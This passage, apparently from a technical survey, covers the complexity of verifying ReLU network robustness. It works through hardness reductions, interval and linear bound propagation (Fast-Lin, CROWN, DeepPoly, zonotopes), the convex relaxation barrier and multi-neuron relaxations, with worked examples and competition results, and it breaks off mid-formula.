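The 3-SAT reduction uses one input per variable, so it does not show that the problem is hard for networks with few inputs. For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues reduce from a version of Clique in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Their network has only k inputs, and the value of each input selects a node of one colour.

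Each node gets a number from the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, …, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The network then adds up two kinds of functions, each with values between 0 and 1:

- For each colour, a function of that colour's input rises to 1 at the number of each node of that colour and is 0 at distances of 1/8 or more from all of them.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of the two inputs rises to 1 at the sum belonging to each edge between the colours. It is 0 at distances of 1/4 or more from all these sums.

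Each peak takes three ReLUs. There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 functions, so the output is at most T, and it reaches T if the inputs select a clique. An output above T − 1 requires every function to be positive. Each input is then within 1/8 of some node's number, and each pair of inputs sums to within 1/4 of the sum of two node numbers. Since all these sums are different whole numbers, the two selected nodes must have an edge between them. The maximum is therefore T if a clique exists and at most T − 1 otherwise.

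For example, a graph could have two red nodes numbered 1 and 2, a green node numbered 4 and a blue node numbered 8. Its edges are 1–4, 4–8 and 2–8, whose endpoints sum to 5, 12 and 10. The two possible selections, (1, 4, 8) and (2, 4, 8), each lack one edge and give an output of 5, while T is 6. Adding the edge 1–8, whose endpoints sum to 9, raises the output at (1, 4, 8) to 6.

This also applies to local robustness. Suppose the predicted class always scores T − 1/2, the rival's score is the network's output, and every input ranges from 0 to an odd number larger than all node numbers. At the centre of this box, each input is halfway between two whole numbers, so the functions for the single colours are all 0 and the prediction holds. The prediction holds on the whole box if and only if there is no clique.

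Each additional layer can evaluate another level of "and" and "or", so it moves the problem up a class in the W-hierarchy. With unlimited depth, a single input is enough for NP-hardness, because its digits can encode k choices that successive layers extract. Spreading the choices over d inputs reduces the number of layers needed to about k/d. The amount of information the network can extract therefore depends on the product of inputs and layers, as does the exponent in the enumeration method.

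### Narrow networks

The networks in these reductions have many neurons per layer. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead limit the width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and let the depth grow. They ask whether, in an ordinary network with a single input between 0 and 1, some input makes the output satisfy a given linear condition. This has the form of a robustness question because the interval from 0 to 1 is the ball of radius 1/2 around 1/2.

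| Permitted inputs | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers from 0 to 1 | polynomial time | open | open | NP-complete |
| Only numbers that encode an assignment | polynomial time | open | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A network of width 1 is easy because its output only rises or only falls, and its graph has few pieces. At greater widths, one input can encode a full true/false assignment. Bournez and colleagues write the assignment as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. With two variables, the valid numbers are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Valid numbers that start with 1 lie below 1/2 and those that start with 3 lie above 3/4, so the network can change its output gradually in the gap. Binary digits would not work because the leading digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions.

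Most numbers between 0 and 1 encode no assignment, and a reduction has to prevent them from satisfying the condition by accident. Bournez and colleagues do this with a block of width 2, repeated once per variable. After all n repetitions, its output is zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid numbers. Everywhere else, the output has to stay far enough from zero, because later layers can magnify tiny errors exponentially. The total width is 4 because the network has to carry this output along while other neurons check the clauses.

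*Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a different setting, in which a fixed network of width 4 with four inputs and four outputs runs repeatedly, each time on its own previous output. The question is whether some starting point in a given region reaches a target region. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- If the limit is in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 symbols to write, the problem is NP-complete.
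- If the limit is in binary, 1,000 takes only ten digits, and a short description allows exponentially many steps. The problem is then complete for NEXP, the class that allows exponential time where NP allows polynomial time. Since NEXP is strictly larger than NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P = NP.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable, because the repeated network can simulate any computer program.

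The results for step counts written in binary and for unlimited steps matter for a controller whose decisions affect its next input. A classifier runs only once per image, so its robustness problem remains in coNP. When the step count is written in unary, copying the repeated network once per step produces an ordinary deep network, which gives a second proof that width 4 is enough for NP-completeness.

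### Random noise on the weights

Hard instances might depend on exact relationships between weights that a small random change would destroy. This happens with the simplex method for linear programming, which is slow on specially constructed inputs but fast on average once they are slightly perturbed. Smoothed analysis measures an algorithm's expected running time when an adversary chooses the instance and random noise then changes its numbers.

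Soltanalian applies this model to ReLU networks. Every weight and bias, originally between −1 and 1, receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The result is clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded to finitely many digits. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every original network, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time randomized algorithm with a small error probability. Most researchers consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

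The basic 3-SAT reduction is too sensitive to noise for the proof. Its margin is at least 1/6 away from zero for every formula, but the total effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. Under Soltanalian's estimates, the expected bound on this effect exceeds 1/6 at 20 clauses.

Soltanalian therefore uses Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. By the identity from the previous section, the network's maximum is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most m/3 − m/30 for the others. A threshold halfway between these two values is at least m/60 from the maximum in either case.

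The noise moves the output by less than about 0.009m on average, and the random variation grows only like the square root of m. The gap therefore remains, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). To solve the original problem, one would build the network, add the noise, and run the verifier with a time limit.

The proof no longer works at twice the noise level, because the same estimate of the average movement is then larger than m/60. Verification may well remain hard there. More importantly, the theorem shows only that some networks stay hard to verify after a small change. These networks still encode 3-SAT formulas, so the theorem implies nothing about typical trained networks.

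### Few unstable neurons

If k neurons are unstable on the ball, certification requires solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs per rival class, one for each combination of those neurons' states. Wurm's proof that certification is in coNP for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms uses the same linear programs.

Certification is thus fixed-parameter tractable in k, though it is not believed to be in the number of inputs. With 20 unstable neurons, a verifier has about a million linear programs to solve, regardless of how many stable neurons the network has. With no unstable neurons, a single linear program is enough. For the ℓ∞ ball, even that is unnecessary, because the lowest margin is g(x₀) minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

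Identifying exactly which neurons are unstable can be as hard as certification, because it requires the exact range of each pre-activation. In practice, a verifier computes bounds on these ranges and treats a neuron as unstable unless the bounds prove it stable. The count k then includes some stable neurons, which slows verification but does not affect correctness.

In the 3-SAT network, all 4m neurons are unstable, so this method does not help. Under ETH, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to o(k) in general, because ETH also implies that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of clauses. Fewer neurons are usually unstable when the radius is small, and some training methods are designed to reduce their number.

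### Convex margins

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so minimising it over a ball is easy. Requiring every weight after the first hidden layer to be zero or positive guarantees a convex margin.

For such a network, a single linear program finds the lowest margin over an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball. It replaces each equation y = ReLU(z) with the two inequalities y ≥ z and y ≥ 0. These allow y to exceed ReLU(z), but a larger y cannot lower the output, so the minimum is the same as if every y equaled ReLU(z).

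The two-neuron network has a convex margin at inputs where it predicts the other class. At (1, 0), its two ReLUs add up to 2, which exceeds the constant score of 1, so the network predicts the class that was the rival at the origin. The margin is then ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1, and a single linear program finds its exact minimum, whereas the exact calculation from the origin needed four cases. For ε = 0.4, the program minimises y₁ + y₂ − 1 subject to y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, y₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0. Adding the first two inequalities gives y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1.2, so the minimum is 0.2, at (0.6, 0).

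Certifying the class with the constant score is the hard direction, because it requires the maximum of a convex function. Soltanalian gives an example based on Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network has one input between 0 and 1 per node and computes the sum of

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

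over all edges. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. One can therefore move the inputs to 0 or 1 one at a time, choosing the better end each time, without ever lowering the output. The maximum is then the size of the largest cut.

Suppose the rival's score is this output and the predicted class always scores c − 1/2 for some whole number c ≥ 1. The network is then robust on the whole box if and only if no cut contains c or more edges. The largest cut of a triangle has two edges, so the network for a triangle is robust if the predicted class scores 5/2 but not if it scores 3/2. All output weights of this network are positive, as in the easy case, and only the direction of the optimisation has changed.

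If a two-class network has margin g for one class, it has margin −g for the other. Both are convex only if g is linear. A nonlinear network can therefore have a convex margin for at most one class, and certifying inputs of the other class requires a different method.

### Lipschitz constants

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the size of the input change that causes it. An upper bound on the margin function's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, so computing the constant exactly would be useful.

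The Lipschitz constant of a piecewise-linear function is the size of the largest gradient in any linear region. That size is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries if the inputs are measured in ℓ∞, its Euclidean length for ℓ2, and its largest absolute entry for ℓ1. The two-neuron network has gradients (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 0), so its Lipschitz constant is 2 in all three norms.

Larger networks have too many regions to check this way. Froese and colleagues credit Virmaux and Scaman (2018) with the first hardness result, for ℓ2, and Jordan and Dimakis (2020) with an early result on approximation, for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The results of Froese and colleagues cover every ℓp, including ℓ∞.

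| What is NP-hard | Norms | Hidden layers | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | ℓ2 | 1 | Virmaux and Scaman |
| Approximation within a factor of order N^(1−c), for any constant c > 0 | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 2 | Jordan and Dimakis |
| Exact computation | every ℓp | 1 | Froese and colleagues |
| Approximation within any factor | every ℓp | 2 | Froese and colleagues |

Froese and colleagues also show that both problems in the last two rows are W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. To prove this for approximating the Lipschitz constant, they take a network for which it is hard to tell whether the output is ever positive and add a ReLU after the output. If the original output is never positive, the new network always returns 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive, so approximating it within any factor is enough to distinguish the two cases.

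The proof for exact computation modifies the clique network by adding an input y that shifts all the other inputs by T·y. Each of the T functions then has slope 8T in the direction of y wherever it is rising. If a clique exists, all of them can rise together, which gives a total slope of 8T². Without a clique, at least one function is always flat, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 8T² − 8.

Convexity also makes the Lipschitz constant easier to compute, but how much easier depends on the norm. For networks with no negative weights after the first hidden layer, Froese and colleagues compute the ℓ1 constant with 2d linear programs, two for each entry of the gradient. The ℓ∞ constant needs 2ᵈ programs, one for each combination of signs, so computing it is fixed-parameter tractable in d. Computing the ℓ2 constant remains W[1]-hard in d even with one hidden layer. For convex networks with one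 hidden layer, however, a randomized algorithm approximates the constant in any norm to within a factor of 1 + η, for any chosen η > 0, in time exponential in d but polynomial in the number of neurons.

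## Bounding the output with intervals and linear functions

Because the problem is NP-hard, no fast method can always find the lowest margin unless P = NP, but a fast method can find a lower bound on it. A sound but incomplete verifier first finds a range for every pre-activation that holds throughout the ball. It then replaces each unstable ReLU with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints satisfied by every input-output pair the ReLU can produce. Finally, it uses these constraints to derive a lower bound on the margin function g.

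The real network also satisfies the constraints, so its margin never falls below this bound. If the bound is positive, the network scores the predicted class above that rival everywhere in the ball. If the bound is zero or negative, the verifier returns "unknown", because either an adversarial input exists or the relaxation is too loose.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, working from the input to the output. Suppose a layer computes z = Wy + b, and its inputs y lie between the vectors l and u. A pre-activation is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. The bounds for the whole layer are therefore

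lower bound on z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,
upper bound on z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive entries of W and W⁻ only the negative ones. Since ReLU never decreases, its output lies between the ReLUs of these two bounds.

In the two-neuron network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2ε to 2ε when the inputs lie in the box of radius ε around the origin. Each ReLU then outputs between 0 and 2ε, so g ≥ 1 − 4ε. This certifies every radius below 1/4, which is half the true boundary distance. At ε = 0.4 the bound is −0.6, but the lowest margin is 0.2. The margin would reach −0.6 only if both pre-activations were 0.8 at once. The first is 0.8 only at (0.4, 0.4) and the second only at (0.4, −0.4), but the intervals don't capture the pre-activations' dependence on the same inputs.

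This loss grows with depth. A linear layer maps an interval with centre c and radius r to one with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries, so terms that would cancel in W add up in the radius. The pre-activations in the example come from the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and applying this matrix twice doubles every input. If a network applied it ten times with no ReLUs in between, the outputs would range over ±32ε, while intervals would give ±1024ε.

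*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* measures the effect on MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.02. Splitting a network across two GPUs required intervals for some hidden neurons in place of the linear bounds described below. With four layers of 256 neurons, the lower bounds on the outputs dropped by up to 5.6. With six layers, they dropped by up to 792, far too much to prove anything.

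The advantage of intervals is speed. In centre-and-radius form, they take about as much computation as running the network twice, which is fast enough for use in a training loss.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Take an unstable neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Over this range, the graph of ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The straight line through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), has slope u/(u − l), so its equation is

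y = u(z − l)/(u − l).

ReLU is convex, so between l and u its graph never goes above the line joining (l, 0) and (u, u). It also never goes below 0 or below z. The three inequalities y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Its area is u·|l|/2, so halving both bounds on z leaves a quarter of the area. Stable neurons need no relaxation because ReLU is linear between their bounds.

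Minimising g over all the triangles at once is a linear program. Faster methods keep only one line above each ReLU and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is y = αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. This lower line never exceeds ReLU(z), because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

### Substituting from the output back to the input

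Fast-Lin (Weng et al., 2018) uses these lines to bound the margin by a linear function of the input. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) work the same way but choose the lower slopes differently.

The procedure starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant:

1. Replace each output y in the sum. If the neuron is always active, y becomes z, and if it is always inactive, y becomes 0. If it is unstable, y becomes αz when its coefficient is positive and u(z − l)/(u − l) when its coefficient is negative.
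2. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and collect the terms.
3. Repeat both steps for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. The result is an inequality g(x) ≥ a·x + c that holds on the whole ball.
4. Minimise the right-hand side over the ball. The minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖*, where ‖a‖* is the dual norm of a.

The sign rule in step 1 makes the result a lower bound. No term may exceed its true value, so y needs a lower bound when its coefficient is positive and an upper bound when its coefficient is negative.

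The dual norm of a linear function's coefficients is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can lower the function. As with gradients in the Lipschitz constant, it is the sum of the absolute coefficients for the ℓ∞ ball, their Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the largest absolute coefficient for ℓ1.

Step 1 requires l and u for every hidden neuron, and the same procedure computes them one layer at a time. The first layer is linear in the input, so step 4 gives its ranges exactly. These ranges determine the lines for the first layer, those lines give the ranges for the second layer, and so on. Bounding z from below gives l, and bounding −z from below gives −u.

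For the two-neuron network on the ℓ∞ ball, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε. Both ReLUs have coefficient −1 in g and therefore get this line:

g(x) ≥ 1 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε] = 1 − 2ε − x₁ ≥ 1 − 3ε.

Here x₂ cancels, which cannot happen with intervals. The bound certifies every radius below 1/3. At ε = 0.4 the bound is −0.2, which is closer to the true value of 0.2 but still inconclusive. The relaxation reaches −0.2 at the input (0.4, 0), where both ReLUs output 0.4 but the upper lines allow 0.6.

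The result also depends on the norm. On the ℓ1 ball, both pre-activations range only from −ε to ε, so the upper line is z/2 + ε/2, and the same steps give g ≥ 1 − 2ε. This certifies every radius below 1/2, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

Linear bounds are also exact whenever every neuron is stable. Around the input (1, 0), where the network predicts the other class, both neurons stay active for every ℓ∞ radius below 1/2, so substitution gives the exact bound 2x₁ − 1 ≥ 1 − 2ε. Interval bounds give only 1 − 4ε, even though the network is linear on the whole ball.

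#### A second hidden layer

Let s be the sum of the two ReLU outputs, and suppose a second hidden layer changes the margin to 1/2 − ReLU(s − 1/2), which leaves the decision boundary unchanged. At ε = 0.3, the first layer's upper lines give s ≤ x₁ + 0.6 ≤ 0.9, and its lower lines, with slope 0, give s ≥ 0. The new pre-activation s − 1/2 therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.4.

The new ReLU has a negative coefficient, so step 1 replaces it with its upper line, which simplifies to (4/9)s. Substituting once more gives

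1/2 − (4/9)s ≥ 1/2 − (4/9)(x₁ + 0.6) ≥ 0.1.

The network is therefore robust at this radius. The true minimum is 0.4.

### Choosing the lower slopes

Fast-Lin sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Weng and colleagues chose this slope for speed, since it lets a single set of coefficients serve for both the lower and the upper bound on a neuron. However, the lower line then takes negative values, which a ReLU never does. In the network with the second hidden layer, Fast-Lin's slopes are 1/2 and give s ≥ x₁ ≥ −0.3, which is looser than the obvious bound s ≥ 0.

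DeepPoly and the usual version of CROWN choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines. This area is

(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2,

so the best slope is 1 if u is greater than |l| and 0 if it is smaller. The rule looks at one neuron at a time, and the slope with the smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin.

α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes to raise the final bound. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 3 and the margin

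0.7 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1)/2.

The second neuron is always active, so the margin equals 0.2 + ReLU(x) − x/2, and its minimum is 0.2 at x = 0. The lower line for the first neuron gives the bound 0.2 + (α − 1/2)x, whose minimum depends on α:

| Slope α | Chosen by | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the methods here | −1.3 |
| 1 | DeepPoly and the usual CROWN | −0.3 |
| 3/4 | Fast-Lin | −0.05 |
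| 1/2 | α-CROWN, after optimisation | 0.2 |

Only the last slope proves that the class does not change. α-CROWN searches for it by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. Here, starting from 3/4, the search lowers α to 1/2. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness.

In a deep network, the slopes in one layer also affect the ranges of the neurons in later layers. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore optimises the bounds on hidden neurons and on the output jointly, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

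Optimising the slopes does not improve the bound for the two-neuron network at the origin. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients, so the bound uses only their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

### The dual of Wong and Kolter

Wong and Kolter (2018) derived bounds of the same kind from the linear program over the triangles. Every linear program has a dual, which assigns a non-negative weight to each inequality and adds the weighted inequalities. If the sum implies that g is at least some number, that number is a valid lower bound, even if the weights are not optimal.

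Let y₁ and y₂ be the ReLU outputs of the two-neuron network. On the ℓ∞ ball, y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε, and x₁ ≤ ε. Adding these three inequalities, each with weight 1, gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3ε, so g ≥ 1 − 3ε.

For a ReLU with a positive coefficient, the relevant inequalities are y ≥ z and y ≥ 0. Adding α times the first to (1 − α) times the second gives y ≥ αz, the lower line from before, so choosing a lower slope means choosing dual weights.

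Wong and Kolter set the weights with a formula instead of solving the linear program. Weng and colleagues point out that this formula leads to exactly the same procedure for bounding each layer as Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin searches for the largest certified radius with binary search, while Wong and Kolter use Newton's method.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope also captures how neurons depend on each other, but it is computed forwards from the input. It represents every quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the two-neuron network, x₁ = εe₁ and x₂ = εe₂, so the pre-activations are ε(e₁ + e₂) and ε(e₁ − e₂).

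Linear layers transform these expressions exactly. An unstable ReLU lies between Fast-Lin's two parallel lines, and a new symbol describes its position between them. For the first neuron this gives

y₁ = ε(e₁ + e₂)/2 + ε/2 + (ε/2)e₃,

and the second neuron gets the same expression with −e₂ and a new symbol e₄. In the sum y₁ + y₂, the e₂ terms cancel, leaving εe₁ + ε + (ε/2)(e₃ + e₄). This is at most 3ε, so the zonotope gives the same bound as Fast-Lin, g ≥ 1 − 3ε.

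### What the bounds cost

The table compares the methods on the two-neuron network with the ℓ∞ norm. The second column gives the number of steps, up to constant factors, for a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each and about n inputs.

| Method | Steps | Lower bound on g | Certifies radii below | Bound at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Ln² | 1 − 4ε | 1/4 | −0.6 |
| Zonotopes | L²n³ | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | −0.2 |
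| Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, Wong and Kolter | L²n³ | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | −0.2 |
| α-CROWN | L²n³ per gradient step | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | −0.2 |
| Exact minimum | exponential in the worst case | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 | 0.2 |

Substituting backwards from a single margin takes about Ln² steps, about as many as running the network once. Most of the computation goes to the hidden neurons, because each needs its own substitution. A common compromise uses intervals for the hidden neurons and linear bounds only for the margin. For the two-neuron network, this is as tight as substituting for every neuron, since intervals are exact for the first layer on an ℓ∞ ball.

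Zonotopes require a similar amount of computation for a different reason. Every unstable neuron adds a symbol, and the verifier has to process all the symbols collected so far at each later layer.

Memory can also limit these methods. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* describes a test on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs used almost 27 gigabytes on a single GPU. When α-CROWN ran as part of branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, the slopes took up more memory than the weights.

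### Fast-Lin and exact distances in 2018

Weng and colleagues tested how close Fast-Lin comes to the boundary distance on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer, which are small enough for Reluplex to find the exact distance. They also solved the full linear program over the triangles, which gives the best bound possible with this relaxation. The table shows average results under the ℓ∞ norm over 100 images, each with a randomly chosen rival class.

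| Network | Fast-Lin | Full linear program | Exact distance (Reluplex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.031 in 3 milliseconds | 0.032 in 1.9 seconds | 0.078 in 38 seconds |
| Three layers | 0.023 in 6 milliseconds | 0.025 in 7.2 seconds | 0.068 in 11.6 hours |

They repeated the comparison with the second-highest class and the lowest-scoring class as rivals. Across all six cases, the exact distance was 2.2 to 3.4 times Fast-Lin's radius, while Fast-Lin was about 12,000 to 7 million times faster. Solving the full linear program raised the radius by only 3 to 8 percent, so most of the gap comes from the triangles, not from Fast-Lin's choice of lines.

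For larger networks, Weng and colleagues could only compare Fast-Lin's radius with the distance to adversarial examples found by an attack. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius was 0.008 and the attack's average distance was 0.130, a ratio of about 16. On a six-layer network for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, the ratio was 21. The distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the radius and the attack's distance, so these ratios may overstate how loose the bounds are.

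The radius also depended heavily on the training method. On a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin's average radius was 0.022 after ordinary training and 0.173 after training on adversarial examples.

### Their role in current verifiers

In 2025 and 2026, the best tools at the annual verification competition combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on GPUs. They compute a bound for each case and split the case further only if the bound is inconclusive. α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026. Vibecheck, which combines linear bounds with zonotopes and other techniques, came second. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, came third.

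SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant that Kaulen built as a deliberately simple baseline, shows how much linear bounds can prove without splitting. It first runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. If neither proves the property, it returns "unknown". Ladner and colleagues report how many properties it proved in each set of test problems.

| Test problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
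|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA benchmark) | 21 | 25 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 0 | 127 |
| Whole main track | 544 | 1,982 |

Splitting explains only part of the difference, because α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a GPU and SuperSimple did not. SuperSimple also received 14 penalties for incorrect results, all on networks built from 3-SAT formulas.

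On the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, even intervals can do better than linear bounds if the verifier splits the input ball. Agate, an early-stage tool that does this on a GPU, proved 85 properties there, compared with SuperSimple's 54.

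## Tighter convex relaxations and their limits

Linear bounds on the two-neuron network give only g ≥ 1 − 3ε because they relax each ReLU separately. On the ℓ∞ ball, the pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ each range from −2ε to 2ε. But |z₁| + |z₂| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is at most 2ε. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) therefore form a diamond, while the separate ranges allow the whole square around it.

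Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the diamond gives

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2 ≤ x₁ + ε ≤ 2ε.

So g ≥ 1 − 2ε, which is the exact minimum.

A relaxation that constrains each output y only through its own pre-activation z cannot give a bound better than 1 − 3ε, because no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter than the triangle. At the input (ε, 0), where both pre-activations equal ε, the triangles let both outputs reach 1.5ε.

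Every point of the triangle is a weighted average of real pairs (z, y). The point (ε, 1.5ε) is the average of (2ε, 2ε) with weight 3/4 and (−2ε, 0) with weight 1/4. For the same weighted average of inputs to put both neurons at this point, inputs with z₁ = 2ε would need 3/4 of the weight, and so would inputs with z₂ = 2ε. This is impossible because no input has both properties and the two shares add up to more than 1.

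### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much a better algorithm could gain while still relaxing each neuron separately. They considered all verifiers that replace each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over its pre-activation range. On ReLU networks, none of these verifiers can give tighter bounds than the linear program over all the triangles.

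The Lagrangian dual of the original, unrelaxed problem moves the network's equations into the objective with adjustable multipliers. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from this dual is exactly the same as the best bound from the convex relaxation. This limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier, applies to Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes and Wong and Kolter's method.

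The limit also depends on the ranges of the hidden pre-activations. To measure the limit, Salman and colleagues computed these ranges layer by layer, solving two linear programs per hidden neuron, and then solved one more program per rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

They compared the results on MNIST by robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which an adversarial example exists within ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this share and a verifier gives an upper bound. The table shows three results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Integer programming is exact, but here it had a one-hour time limit, so it sometimes gives only a range.

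| Training | ε | Attack | Integer programming | Full linear program | Wong and Kolter's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, integer programming proved that the true robust error is at most 13.48%, so at least 12.9% of the test images are robust but the relaxation could not certify them. In all seven tests on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the full linear program closed 3% to 36% of the gap between Wong and Kolter's formula and the attack. It did better on the networks trained on the bound, where the remaining gap was only a few percentage points.

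Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the distances the attack found, on convolutional networks and networks with up to nine hidden layers. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may arise because the attack missed closer adversarial examples, but they agree with Weng and colleagues' finding that solving the full linear program barely improves on Fast-Lin.

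### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains the outputs of a group of ReLUs jointly. *k-ReLU*, also known as kPoly, was an early example. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes how k-ReLU divides a layer's neurons into disjoint groups of k. Each group has 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and each combination gives a polytope, a region with flat faces, on which all k ReLUs are linear. The method then takes the convex hull of these polytopes, the smallest convex set containing them all.

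In the two-neuron network, k = 2 puts both ReLUs in one group. The verifier first bounds z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, as well as z₁ and z₂ themselves, which gives it the diamond. The four combinations divide the diamond into four pieces, whose corners are its centre and its four tips. The convex hull of the corresponding points (z₁, z₂, y₁, y₂) has five faces. Four of them are the usual lower bounds y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ z₁, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ z₂, and the fifth is

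y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + ε.

Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives the same inequality with 2ε in place of ε. The joint constraint is therefore tighter by ε, which is all the slack introduced by the triangle relaxations.

The computation grows exponentially with group size. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations if they are all in one group. Splitting them into 50 pairs gives 200 combinations in total, and splitting them into 20 groups of five gives 640, but disjoint groups miss any dependence between neurons in different groups. Computing the hulls also takes time, and each hull can add many inequalities to the linear program. PRIMA, a 2022 method by Müller and colleagues, reduces this work by approximating the hulls. The approximation must contain the true hull to keep the verifier sound, so it is somewhat looser.

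### One neuron and all its inputs

Another way past the barrier is to handle one ReLU at a time but constrain its output y using the neuron's individual inputs, not only their weighted sum z. Anderson and colleagues (2018) used this approach to relax a linear layer together with the ReLUs that follow it. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) used it to build faster verifiers in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*.

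Suppose a neuron has inputs vᵢ with positive weights wᵢ, and each vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. (For a negative weight, swap the roles of the two bounds.) For any set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their lower bounds and all others are at their upper bounds. Take a set I with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and one more input h that would make ℓ(I ∪ {h}) negative. Then

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(vₕ − lₕ)/(uₕ − lₕ),

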